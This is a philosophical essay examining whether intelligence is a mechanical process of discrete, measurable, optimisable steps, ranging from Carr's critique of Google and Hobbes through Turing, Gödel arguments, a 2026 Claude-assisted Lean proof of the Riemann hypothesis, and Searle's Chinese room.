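# Is intelligence a mechanical process? Discrete steps, measurement, optimisation, and what they leave out

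## The claim and where it came from

The mechanical view of intelligence holds that intelligence is the output of a mechanical process with discrete steps that can be isolated, measured and optimised. Versions of this idea go back at least to the seventeenth century, and much of cognitive science, the study of how minds take in and use information, starts from some version of it. This wording comes from Nicholas Carr's *Is Google Making Us Stupid?* (2008), a cover essay in the American magazine *The Atlantic*. Carr stated the view in order to object to it.

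Carr, who writes about technology and business, began by complaining that after years of reading online he could no longer stay with a long book. Late in the essay he wrote that the plans of the people who ran Google suggest a belief that intelligence comes from "a series of discrete steps that can be isolated, measured, and optimized." He added that Google's world has little room for contemplation, which is sustained attention to something without trying to reach a result. In that world, he wrote, "ambiguity is not an opening for insight but a bug to be fixed," and the brain is seen as an old computer that lacks speed and storage.

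Carr inferred this from remarks by Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and by Eric Schmidt, its chief executive at the time. Nobody he quotes had said it explicitly. Schmidt called Google "a company that's founded around the science of measurement" and said it was trying to "systematize everything" it did. Brin told *Newsweek* in 2004 that people would be better off with all the world's information attached directly to their brains, or with an artificial brain smarter than their own. Page said the ultimate search engine would be at least as smart as a person, and said in 2007 that Google was "really trying to build artificial intelligence".

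These remarks are weak evidence for such a specific belief. Schmidt was describing how a firm operates. Brin was talking about the supply of information, and in another 2004 interview, which Carr excerpted in his blog post *The leap*, he said he wanted so much of it so that a person could "discern what is most relevant and correct". This suggests he did not think more storage was enough on its own.

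Page came closest, in a February 2007 talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, where he argued from the size of the human genome. In the transcript that James Bowery (2007) posted in *Google Founder*, a thread on an online discussion group, Page says that a person's DNA is about 600 megabytes compressed, which is smaller than any modern operating system, and that this includes whatever boots up the brain. He concludes that the brain's program is probably not very complicated, and that artificial intelligence will take a great deal of computation and not so many clever algorithms, though he calls this a guess. (An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions that a person or a machine can follow without judgement.) Modha (2007), in *Google and AI*, passed on a report of the same talk in much the same terms.

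Page's guess doesn't account for learning. Six hundred megabytes limits only what a person starts with, and Bowery noted later in the thread that people receive a second inheritance through words and culture. Even if Page was right that the brain is a mechanism, we still wouldn't know whether anyone can isolate its steps. If anything, Page expected computing power to make up for not knowing them in detail. He also said that "some people at Google" were trying to build artificial intelligence, whereas Carr attributes the effort to the whole company.

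Carr attributes the mechanical view to these men on the basis of a few remarks. He calls their assumption "unsettling" but does not refute it. His evidence is about how the internet affects readers, and he acknowledges that anecdotes don't prove much and that readers should be sceptical of his scepticism. He even finds the wish to build an artificial intelligence natural, perhaps admirable. The belief is still not a straw man, because other people have held large parts of it, with better arguments than Page's. It may also be true whether or not anyone at Google believed it.

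### Five claims in one sentence

The sentence contains five claims about intelligence.

1. It is mechanical. Causes or fixed rules carry the process from beginning to end, and nothing from outside them has to step in.
2. It is discrete. The process moves through separate states with nothing in between, where a continuous process would change smoothly.
3. It is separable. An investigator can divide it into parts, and can study or change one part while leaving the others alone.
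4. It is measurable. Numbers can track how much of it there is, or how well it is going.
5. It is optimisable. There is some quantity worth raising or lowering, and a way to do it.

Accepting one of these claims is not a reason to accept the rest, though people tend to do so. A clock's pendulum is mechanical, but its swing is continuous, because the bob passes through every position between one end and the other. The ticking comes from a different part, the escapement, which lets the wheels move on by one notch at a time. A four-digit bicycle lock is discrete, since each dial clicks from one number to the next, but a thief cannot solve a well-made one digit by digit, because three right digits feel exactly like none. Conversely, the flow from two bath taps is continuous, but anyone can turn down the hot without touching the cold.

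Something can be measured without being divided into parts. A cook can take a soup's temperature without separating the ingredients, and the reading is valid even though it doesn't show what is in the pot. Measuring something also doesn't make it controllable. People have recorded rainfall for centuries without being able to do much about it. Even if they could control it, the figures alone wouldn't settle how much rain is best, because a farmer and a couple marrying outdoors would want different amounts. Something can also be optimised without isolating its parts. Farmers raised milk yields by breeding from their best cows long before anyone knew about genes.

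The claims are not fully independent. Optimising something requires a way to tell better from worse, which is a crude form of measurement, and a process must have steps before anyone can isolate them. Still, the examples show that evidence for one claim does not establish all five, though people often infer that it does. A test score that predicts school marks would not show that the mind has separable parts. Nor would a good argument that thinking is continuous show that it isn't mechanical, since the pendulum's motion is both.

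The mechanical view is easy to confuse with three related ideas in philosophy. Computationalism is the theory that thinking is a kind of computation, which in people the brain carries out. Functionalism is the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. On this theory, pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that causes wincing and a wish for it to stop, so a silicon creature with a state that did all this would be in pain. A functionalist need not be a computationalist, because something can have a function without computing anything, as a mousetrap does. Reduction means explaining a whole entirely by its parts and how they interact. It requires more than separability, since a coach can study a football team player by player without assuming that the players and their interactions explain everything the team does.

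### From reckoning to the stopwatch

The five claims appeared at different times. In Part I of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that reason "is nothing but Reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting, and not only numbers. Logicians, he said, add two names to make an affirmation and two affirmations to make a syllogism, and lawyers add laws to facts to find out who is in the right. He gave a fuller example a few years later in *Concerning Body*, in the first volume of *The English Works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury*. Someone sees something far off and has the idea of a body. Coming closer, he sees it change place and adds the idea of being animated. Closer still, he hears a voice and sees other signs of a mind, so he adds the idea of being rational. Adding the three ideas gives him the idea of a man.

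Hobbes did not think step-by-step reasoning was the whole of intelligence. He also included prudence, which comes from experience, and he thought people with natural prudence and no science were better off than people who reason from false rules. He considered the signs of prudence always uncertain, because nobody can observe and remember every circumstance that might change the outcome. He was as strict about ambiguity as Google is in Carr's account. He wanted words "purged from ambiguity" by exact definitions, and he barred metaphor from reckoning but allowed it in ordinary talk.

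Hobbes also knew that people get their sums wrong. When two parties dispute an account, he wrote, they must agree on a judge, or else come to blows or leave the matter undecided. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, approved of Hobbes's view of reasoning as computation but hoped to do without the judge. He planned a language with a sign for every simple concept and a combination of signs for every complex one, so that people who disagreed could sit down and say "let us calculate". In drafts of 1679 he tried using numbers as the signs. If *animal* is 2 and *rational* is 3, then *man* is 2 × 3 = 6, and "every man is an animal" is true because 2 divides 6 exactly. If *stone* is 5, "every man is a stone" is false because 5 does not divide 6. This is Hobbes's sum with multiplication in place of addition. The plan depended on a complete list of simple concepts, which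 Leibniz never produced.

Gaspard de Prony, a French engineer, organised people to work in this way, which neither philosopher had done. In the 1790s the revolutionary government wanted new tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions to go with its decimal measures, and de Prony based his plan for making them on Adam Smith's description of the division of labour in a pin factory. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people skilled at calculation turned the formulas into starting numbers and laid out the sheets. Sixty to eighty others then filled in the sheets using only addition and subtraction.

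The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 show how adding could be enough. The gaps between them are 3, 5, 7 and 9, each 2 more than the last. So the next gap is 9 + 2 = 11, the next square is 25 + 11 = 36, and a clerk who has never heard of squaring can continue the list indefinitely. Logarithms don't follow such an exact pattern, but over a short stretch of the table the gaps between the gaps (or the gaps between those) are so nearly constant that the same method works. When the results begin to drift, the clerk needs a new starting number from more senior staff.

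The English mathematician Charles Babbage described the scheme in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), in a chapter on the division of mental labour. He reported that nine-tenths of the lowest group knew no arithmetic beyond adding and subtracting, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more. If the work needed so little knowledge, a machine might do it, and Babbage had been trying to build one since the early 1820s. A century later, Alan Turing's analysis of computing also started from a human clerk with pencil and paper. De Prony's success in producing the tables is evidence that one kind of skilled mental work can be divided into separate tasks, but it is evidence only about that kind. Mathematicians still chose the formulas, and de Prony had no instruction sheet for doing so.

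The practice of timing and improving the steps came from the factory. As Carr tells it, Frederick Winslow Taylor took a stopwatch into the Midvale Steel plant in Philadelphia in the early 1880s and timed the machinists' every movement. He broke each job into small steps, tried different ways of doing each one, and wrote exact instructions from the results, which Carr compares to an algorithm. Output rose sharply, and the men complained that he had made them into automatons. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), Taylor called his goal the "one best method". Carr thinks Google is now doing to mental work what Taylor did to manual work.

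Readers attacked this comparison almost immediately. A blog post of June 2008, *Is Google Making Us Insipid?*, grants that Taylorism and the internet both break things into the smallest possible units. But it objects that Taylorism meant uniformity and repetition, while Carr complains that the internet leaves people scatterbrained. A machinist who makes the same movement all day is not skipping from one thing to the next. Peter Norvig, Google's research director, also disputed the comparison in Elon University's *The 2010 Survey*, a collection of experts' views on the internet's future. He wrote that Carr has it "mostly backwards", because Taylor moved responsibility from workers to managers and fixed one method for each job, while Google gives its workers responsibility and encourages them to change roles.

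The blog post seems right about distraction. Norvig's reply mostly fails to address Carr's worry, because it describes how Google treats its own staff, while Carr was worried about what Google's products do to everyone else. Carr also overlooks that Taylor's managers could sack a man who ignored the instructions, a power that a search engine doesn't have over its users. But even if the comparison between Google and Taylor fails completely, it only means that Carr described Google poorly, and the five claims are as likely as they were before.

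### What intelligence is, and how people should think

One problem is that Carr moves between two questions without saying so: what intelligence is, and how people should think, or how employers, schools and companies should get them to think. His sentence about discrete steps answers the first. In the next paragraph he attacks the idea that "our minds should operate as high-speed data-processing machines", which is about how people should think. He then turns to money, arguing that the more pages people click through, the more data companies can collect and the more advertisements they can show.

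An answer to one question does not settle the other. Taylor's method did not depend on a theory of the mind, and it would have worked equally well whether workers had immortal souls or were entirely mechanical. Someone convinced that the mind is a computer could still recommend long afternoons with a novel, on the ground that the mind works best slowly and without interruption. Experiments would have to determine whether it does.

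In his answer to Elon University's survey, Carr wrote that the internet shifts people away from "a meditative or contemplative intelligence" and toward a utilitarian one. He counts both as intelligence but objects to the change in balance. In his 2008 essay, he explains the harm in mechanical terms. Nerve cells break old connections and form new ones, so people who use a tool for long enough take on some of its qualities. He describes his own case as if something were "reprogramming the memory". Given this explanation, he can hardly object to calling the brain a mechanism. He disputes the other claims, above all the idea that faster thinking is better thinking.

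If Carr is right that tools reshape the people who use them, the two questions are connected in one way. If schools and offices trained a whole population to think in short, timed steps, psychologists who tested that population would find good evidence that thinking works that way. They would then need some way to tell whether they had discovered how minds work in general or only how these people had learned to think.

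## Thinking as a procedure a machine can follow

De Prony's clerks filled in their sheets without understanding them, but de Prony had no general account of which tasks people could do that way. The English mathematician Alan Turing gave one in *On Computable Numbers* (1936). The German mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a method to determine whether any given statement of formal logic is provable. To show that no such method exists, Turing first had to define what counts as a method, so he worked out what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper.

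### A clerk, a strip of paper and a table of rules

Turing imagined a person calculating on paper ruled into squares, and argued that one long strip of squares would do as well as a page. The person uses only finitely many symbols, because among infinitely many some would look too alike to tell apart. For the same reason, Turing allowed only finitely many "states of mind". The person can take in only a few squares at a glance, so comparing two long rows of nines requires counting them off. The next step depends only on the symbols in view and the current state of mind. In each small step, the person changes one symbol or looks at a nearby square, and may enter a new state of mind.

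Turing showed that his analysis could do without the clerk's "state of mind", so it doesn't depend on knowing what goes on in the clerk's head. The clerk could stop after any step and leave a note explaining how to continue, and the note would replace the state of mind. A machine could have a different setting for each possible note.

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that works like this clerk. Here is a machine that adds 1 to a binary number. (Binary notation uses only 0 and 1, so one, two, three and four are 1, 10, 11 and 100.) The machine starts at the left-hand digit and has two states, Seek and Carry.

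- In Seek, on a 0 or a 1: leave it, move one square right and stay in Seek.
- In Seek, on a blank: move one square left and switch to Carry.
- In Carry, on a 1: change it to 0, move one square left and stay in Carry.
- In Carry, on a 0 or a blank: write 1 and stop.

If the strip starts with 11, which is three, the machine runs as follows.

| Step | State | Square in view | Action | Strip afterwards |
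|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seek | first 1 | move right | 11 |
| 2 | Seek | second 1 | move right | 11 |
| 3 | Seek | blank | move left, switch to Carry | 11 |
| 4 | Carry | second 1 | write 0, move left | 10 |
| 5 | Carry | first 1 | write 0, move left | 00 |
| 6 | Carry | blank | write 1, stop | 100 |

The result is 100, or four. The machine leaves the second 1 alone at step 2 and changes it at step 4, because by then the machine is in a different state. The rules include no instruction to add, yet the same four rules would add one to a number a million digits long. Turing also described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other Turing machine if someone writes that machine's rules on its strip. A modern computer does much the same when it runs different programs.

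Shortly before Turing, the American logician Alonzo Church had defined calculation in a way that looked very different, and Turing proved that the two definitions cover exactly the same calculations. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following an algorithm, given unlimited time and paper. It is hard to see how anyone could prove this in the ordinary way, since "calculating by following an algorithm" is an informal idea. People accept it because Turing's analysis of the clerk is convincing and because other attempts to define calculation keep arriving at the same set of calculations.

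Turing's thesis concerns a person who is already following exact rules. It leaves open whether someone who recognises a face or chooses a husband is following any. The thesis is often taken to claim much more, and the philosopher Jack Copeland calls it a fallacy to infer from it that a Turing machine can do whatever a brain can. Turing's account uses discrete symbols because a clerk must be able to tell one from another, and he later said that the nervous system is continuous. Getting from his clerk to a theory of mind required the further claim that thinking in general is like what the clerk does.

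### From calculating to thinking

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made that addition in the 1960s. For the little machine above, being in Carry just means being ready to turn a 1 into a 0 and keep going, or to turn a 0 or a blank into a 1 and stop, whether the machine is made of brass or silicon. In *Psychological Predicates* (1967), Putnam combined functionalism with a computer model by proposing that pain is a state of this sort. An octopus could therefore be in pain even though its brain is quite unlike a human one.

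Ned Block and Jerry Fodor objected in 1972 that the Turing machine was too simple a model of the mind, because it is in only one state at a time, whereas a person can have toothache, want lunch and believe that it is Tuesday all at once. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor in effect put most of the mind on the machine's strip of paper. He held that beliefs and wishes involve sentences in an inner code, and that thinking consists of changing these sentences by rules that depend only on their form. Given "it is raining and it is cold", a rule can delete everything from the "and" onwards and leave "it is raining". The rule uses no information about weather, but if the long sentence is true, so is the short one. Fodor could therefore explain how a purely mechanical process might preserve truth, at least where the reasoning depends on form, whereas Hobbes had called reasoning adding and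 subtracting without explaining why the results should be true.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who worked on both computers and psychology, tried to show that a machine could carry out thinking as a procedure. In 1956, with the programmer Cliff Shaw, they produced the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Whitehead's treatise on logic. It used rules of thumb, such as working backwards from the theorem to a statement that would imply it, instead of trying every possible proof. Newell and Simon then recorded people thinking aloud over puzzles and wrote programs to reproduce the order of their moves.

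In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. The right-hand column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries. The next column is L + L + 1, which is always odd, so R is odd. The left-hand column is 5 + G, plus any carry, so R is more than 5 and must be 7 or 9. People who thought aloud as they worked on the puzzle made inferences like these, with false starts, and a program built from a few simple rules could reproduce much of what they did. By 1976 Newell and Simon were proposing that symbol manipulation is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

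The recordings are good evidence that some thinking goes in steps that an investigator can write down. But thinking aloud captures only what people can put into words, and Newell and Simon chose puzzles with exact rules. Solving an arithmetic puzzle is already much like the work of Turing's clerk, so this is where one would most expect people to follow step-by-step methods.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing considered the objection that no set of rules can tell a person what to do in every circumstance. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but that rule doesn't settle what to do if a fault makes both come on together. The objector concludes that people don't live by a complete set of rules and so are not machines.

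Turing replied that this confuses two meanings of "rule". Rules of conduct are instructions a person can knowingly obey, like stopping at a red light. Laws of behaviour are facts about what a body does, such as that a man squeaks if someone pinches him. People without a complete set of rules of conduct could still be governed by complete laws of behaviour, and only the laws matter to whether a person is a machine. Observation can't establish that there are no such laws, because we could never say we had searched enough. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one.

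This reply seems right, but it defends only part of the mechanical view. Turing's program was entirely mechanical and discrete, yet an outsider could not have isolated its steps by watching its behaviour. If people are like that, the mechanical view may be true of them but of little use to someone trying to time the steps in their thinking.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A more ambitious objection comes from mathematics. A formal system is a set of axioms together with exact rules for deriving theorems from them, so a machine could print the theorems one after another. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel showed that no such system can prove every true sentence of arithmetic, provided that it is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its denial) and covers basic arithmetic. He constructed an arithmetical sentence, G, that is true exactly when the system contains no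 proof of G. If the system proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which amounts to proving the denial of G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which means that G is true.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that this sets people apart from machines. The physicist Roger Penrose took up the idea in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).

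1. Suppose that everything a certain mathematician can prove about arithmetic is what some formal system F can prove.
2. F is consistent and covers basic arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its own sentence G.
4. The mathematician can see that F is consistent, and so can see that G is true.
5. So the mathematician can prove something that F cannot.
6. This contradicts the supposition, so no formal system matches the mathematician, and the mathematician is not a machine.

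The usual objection is that step 4 fails. Putnam pointed out in 1960 that Gödel's reasoning shows the mathematician only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove that too. To do better than F, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent, which might be impossible to find out for a system complicated enough to match a human mathematician. People have been wrong about far simpler systems. The German logician Gottlob Frege spent years on a system for arithmetic that he thought was secure, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him pointing out a contradiction in it.

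Paul Benacerraf, in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), concluded that two possibilities remain. Either I am not a machine, or I am one but cannot establish which machine I am while also knowing that all its output is true. Gödel had concluded in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are problems in arithmetic that no human mind could ever solve. He hoped the first was true, but he didn't think his theorem proved it.

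Lucas treated human inconsistencies as slips that people correct when someone points them out. Mathematicians do correct their slips, but a machine could too. Turing had made a related point in a 1947 lecture, saying that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Gödel's theorem concerns systems that never contradict themselves, so it does not apply to a machine that guesses and is sometimes wrong.

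Penrose tried a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), in which the mathematician doesn't have to inspect F. Suppose she believes she is F. She is sure her own reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads her to a falsehood, so F must be sound. Adding the assumption "I am F" makes a larger system, F′, which must also be sound. A sound system is consistent, so the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But she reached this conclusion using only her own reasoning and the assumption that she is F, and F′ contains both. So F′ has proved its own Gödel sentence, which is impossible for a consistent system. Penrose concludes that she is not F.

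The philosopher David Chalmers replied in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that her confidence in herself is enough to cause the contradiction. Gödel's technique can produce a sentence S that is true exactly when she never comes to believe S. If she believed S, she would believe a falsehood. She is certain that she never does that, so she concludes that she will never believe S. But S follows from that conclusion, so she now believes it. None of this depends on her being a machine, and an immortal soul equally sure of being sound would reach the same contradiction. The natural thing to give up is the certainty, and I find it hard to see what the argument could rest on without it.

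### Checking a proof and finding one

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the number of primes below any large number x differs from a known estimate by not much more than the square root of x. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasters had recently expected a proof in about 2035.

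The proof is written in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. This checking is clerk's work in Turing's sense, because the checker only has to determine whether a rule permits each line, given the axioms and the lines before it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that one independent checker checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend and found no errors.

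A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but a person still has to judge whether the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right to a casual reader, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the wording, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The volunteers who maintain Lean and its library confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that wording, and that several separate checkers accept every step. They certified the proof as correct a day after the release.

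Finding a proof can be just as mechanical in principle. A machine could generate every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check each one. If a statement has a proof, the machine will eventually find it. If there is no proof, the machine may run for ever, and Turing showed, in answer to Hilbert, that no algorithm can always tell in advance when this will happen. Even when a proof exists, this method is usually far too slow. An alphabet of thirty characters gives more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ strings a thousand characters long, and a shortened version of the Riemann proof, which Anthropic staff posted five days after the original, has about 76,000 lines. A practical search therefore has to choose which few possibilities to try. Mathematicians do this with what people call insight, and the Logic Theorist did it on a small scale with rules of thumb.

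The proof bears on the general idea that a machine can check mathematics but never have the ideas. It does not directly refute Lucas and Penrose, who argued that people can see truths beyond a given formal system, because the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be provable within an ordinary one.

According to Alpöge's account, much of which Mowshowitz reprints, the starting point was an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov for an easier relative of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses repeated roots, which differentiation reveals. For example, (x − 3)² has the root 3 twice, and its derivative, 2(x − 3), is also zero at 3. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simplified problem, and he found the right setting in which to try this. His plan used a chain of operations called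 theta lifts, each imitating one repetition of a root. Claude suggested making the chain √X links long for a sum of length X. Alpöge thought this would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

People disagree about how much of the credit belongs to Alpöge. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that current AI could not have done it alone, because a brilliant mathematician guided the work for months. Konstantin Kakaes, writing in Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation*, also thinks the result seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise, but adds that other recent AI results did not. Marcus is right that nobody simply typed in a request to solve the problem, but that doesn't show that Alpöge supplied all the insight, and Alpöge himself says he didn't.

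Claude runs on digital computers, so whatever it contributed came from a long series of discrete operations that a Turing machine could carry out. Mathematicians would have called the √X chain an insight if a colleague had suggested it, so a mechanical process can do at least some of what insight does. Someone might reply that insight is the feeling of suddenly seeing the answer, and that Claude may not have had that feeling. That may be so, but then finding a proof doesn't require it.

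This is strong evidence that a mechanical, discrete process can do creative mathematics, but much weaker evidence that anyone can isolate the steps of creative thought. The steps in the Lean file are those of the finished argument, and they needn't resemble the search that led to it. The computer performs an enormous number of operations such as addition and multiplication, and no single one of them corresponds to "make the chain √X long".

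The proof also doesn't show how human mathematicians work. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more deeply through possible moves than a person could. On his map of five proofs, the Riemann proof draws on 12 fields of mathematics, more than any of the others, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps connect different fields. If Zador is right, Claude and a human mathematician could reach the same theorem in very different ways. But his map describes the finished proof, not the search for it, so it can't show whether Claude searched blindly through everything or was good at spotting connections. Zador also warns that he is not a mathematician and that software produced the map automatically.

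Some critics see little achievement in a proof nobody can follow. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede accept that a machine can check a formal proof without anyone understanding it, but they argue that mathematicians want proofs they can grasp and share. The Riemann proof has so far been hard to follow. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of AI, but as of 22 November the guide still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it does not itself prove. Some of the difficulty may be temporary, because the first version ran to 17 million lines and Alpöge has admitted that he made it long partly as a joke (Landymore, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker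 form of the hypothesis.

De Toffoli and Duede make a good case about what mathematics is for, but that doesn't settle whether a machine can find proofs. A mathematician who learns nothing from the Riemann proof still has to accept that a machine helped to find it. De Toffoli and Duede do identify a difference between people and a Lean checker, since people can take in an argument as a whole and use its ideas elsewhere. Whether this is also a kind of computation depends partly on whether following rules could ever amount to understanding. The philosopher John Searle argued that it could not, using the story of a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese without knowing a word of it.

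## Whether the brain computes, and whether computing is understanding

Searle told this story to attack the idea that anything running the right program has a mind. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, defends a version of that idea in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). In the introduction, which the think tank Antikythera has put online, he imagines a small object full of carbon nanotubes that could replace a failed kidney and last a hundred years. He argues that it would be a kidney because of what it does in the body, and that an object made of different atoms would be one too if it did the same job.

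Living things already use different materials for the same function. Insects and birds fly with wings made of quite different substances, as Agüera y Arcas pointed out in an interview with Crockett (2025), *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, and cells can make their energy-carrying molecule, ATP, with or without oxygen. He also thinks function separates organs from rocks, because a rock broken in half is two rocks, while a kidney broken in half no longer works.

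He takes the same view of intelligence, which he thinks is prediction. His team at Google built the software that suggests the next word on Android phones, and he didn't expect such a program to become intelligent just by getting bigger. But guessing the next word can be hard. One of his examples is a sentence about what Jen's friends decide to do when she hasn't gone outside for days since her dog died. A good guess has to take account of what the friends think Jen is feeling. Multiplication is a simpler case. A program can store the one-digit times table, but there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so a compact program that predicts all their products has to contain a method for multiplying.

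The point about materials is the stronger of the two. A correct proof is still correct if a chip produced it. Agüera y Arcas told Crockett in 2025 that it would get much harder to deny that language models are intelligent once they extended human knowledge, for instance with new proofs, and the Riemann proof came within a year. It is less clear that intelligence is only prediction. After models like Claude learn to predict text, companies train them further, partly by rewarding right answers, so the proof isn't a success for prediction alone. A person can also predict exactly how a quarrel will go without knowing how to stop it.

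He also says little about steps. He counts two functions as equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. One child may know by heart that 6 × 17 is 102 while another works it out, and by this definition they perform the same function. Someone could therefore accept everything he says about kidneys and still doubt that anyone will ever isolate the steps of intelligence.

### The man in the room

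*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to people who claimed that a program by Roger Schank at Yale understood the short stories it answered questions about. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, most people say no, though the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored information about restaurants. Searle asked what it would be like to do the program's work himself.

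1. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and the symbols are squiggles to him.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first batch by shape.
3. He receives a third batch, with rules for handing back certain symbols in response.
4. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program and the symbols he hands back answers, but he knows none of this.
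5. He and the programmers get so good at their jobs that his answers are as good as a native speaker's.
6. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
7. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so running the program isn't enough for understanding.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules, the paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

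The man doesn't understand Chinese, but it doesn't follow that nothing in him does. Someone who had never heard of binary numbers could memorise the four rules of the machine that adds 1 and use them to turn 11 into 100. He would be adding without knowing it. Searle thinks understanding is different, because it involves knowing what the symbols are about. He says the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. But whether the Chinese part knows more than that is the point in dispute, and the man's own impression can't settle it if the understanding isn't his. Searle complains, with some justice, that his opponents beg the question too, since their only reason for finding understanding in the system is that its answers are good.

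The story also depends on a rule book of manageable size. A language model with a hundred billion adjustable numbers does roughly one multiplication with each of them for every word or piece of a word it produces. A man doing one multiplication a second would need about three thousand years for each one. This is a reason to be wary of anyone's sense of what such a man would understand, though it doesn't refute Searle.

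According to the robot reply, the room lacks understanding because it has no contact with the world, so the computer should go inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle points out that this concedes that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he hands out move the legs, but he can't tell which, and he understands no more than before. Again, his argument relies on what the man inside can tell. People see even though a neuron in the visual part of the brain receives only pulses and chemical signals, and nothing in that neuron identifies the eye as their source.

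Searle would say that neurons have something the man and his rules lack. He imagines a network of water pipes with one connection for every synapse (a junction between neurons) in a Chinese speaker's brain, and a man opening and shutting valves to copy the pattern of firing. He finds it absurd that the man and pipes together understand Chinese. He thinks understanding depends on the brain's causal power to produce mental states, and that a program copies only the pattern of firing. He doesn't say what gives the brain this power. He thinks only investigation could show whether something else could have it, just as only investigation could show whether a chemical other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

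None of this is an argument against machine intelligence, if intelligence means solving problems and answering questions well. Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect. He also accepts that people are machines and that machines can think, so he doesn't dispute that intelligence is mechanical. His argument is about understanding, which is also different from consciousness, or having experiences at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding language.

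### Whether a rock runs a program

Searle made a second objection in passing. If people chose to treat food as information, he wrote, they could describe his stomach as running a program. Whether something computes would then depend on the observer, and "the brain computes" would not be a discovery about the brain.

Putnam, who had once proposed that pain is a state of a machine, offered a proof of something similar in 1988. Chalmers (1996) explains the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A machine that switches between two states, A and B, every minute goes through ABABABA in seven minutes. Over the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07, outside influences keep changing a rock slightly, so it is never in the same physical condition twice. If "A" means any condition the rock is in during the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and "B" means any condition it is in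 during the others, then the rock also goes through ABABABA. The same trick works for any machine that takes no input, however complicated.

Chalmers replies that a program determines what a machine *would* do as well as what it does. If the rules include a move from C to D, the machine must go to D whenever it is in C, even if it never reaches C on a particular day. No such rule holds for the rock. If someone had kicked it at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state that was neither A nor B.

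He admits that this isn't quite enough. An object with a clock that keeps ticking whatever happens, and a dial that stays where someone sets it, would pass the stricter test for implementing every machine without input. But such machines only go through a fixed sequence of states, and nobody would consider one a mind. Machines with input must respond differently to different inputs, which is a much more demanding requirement.

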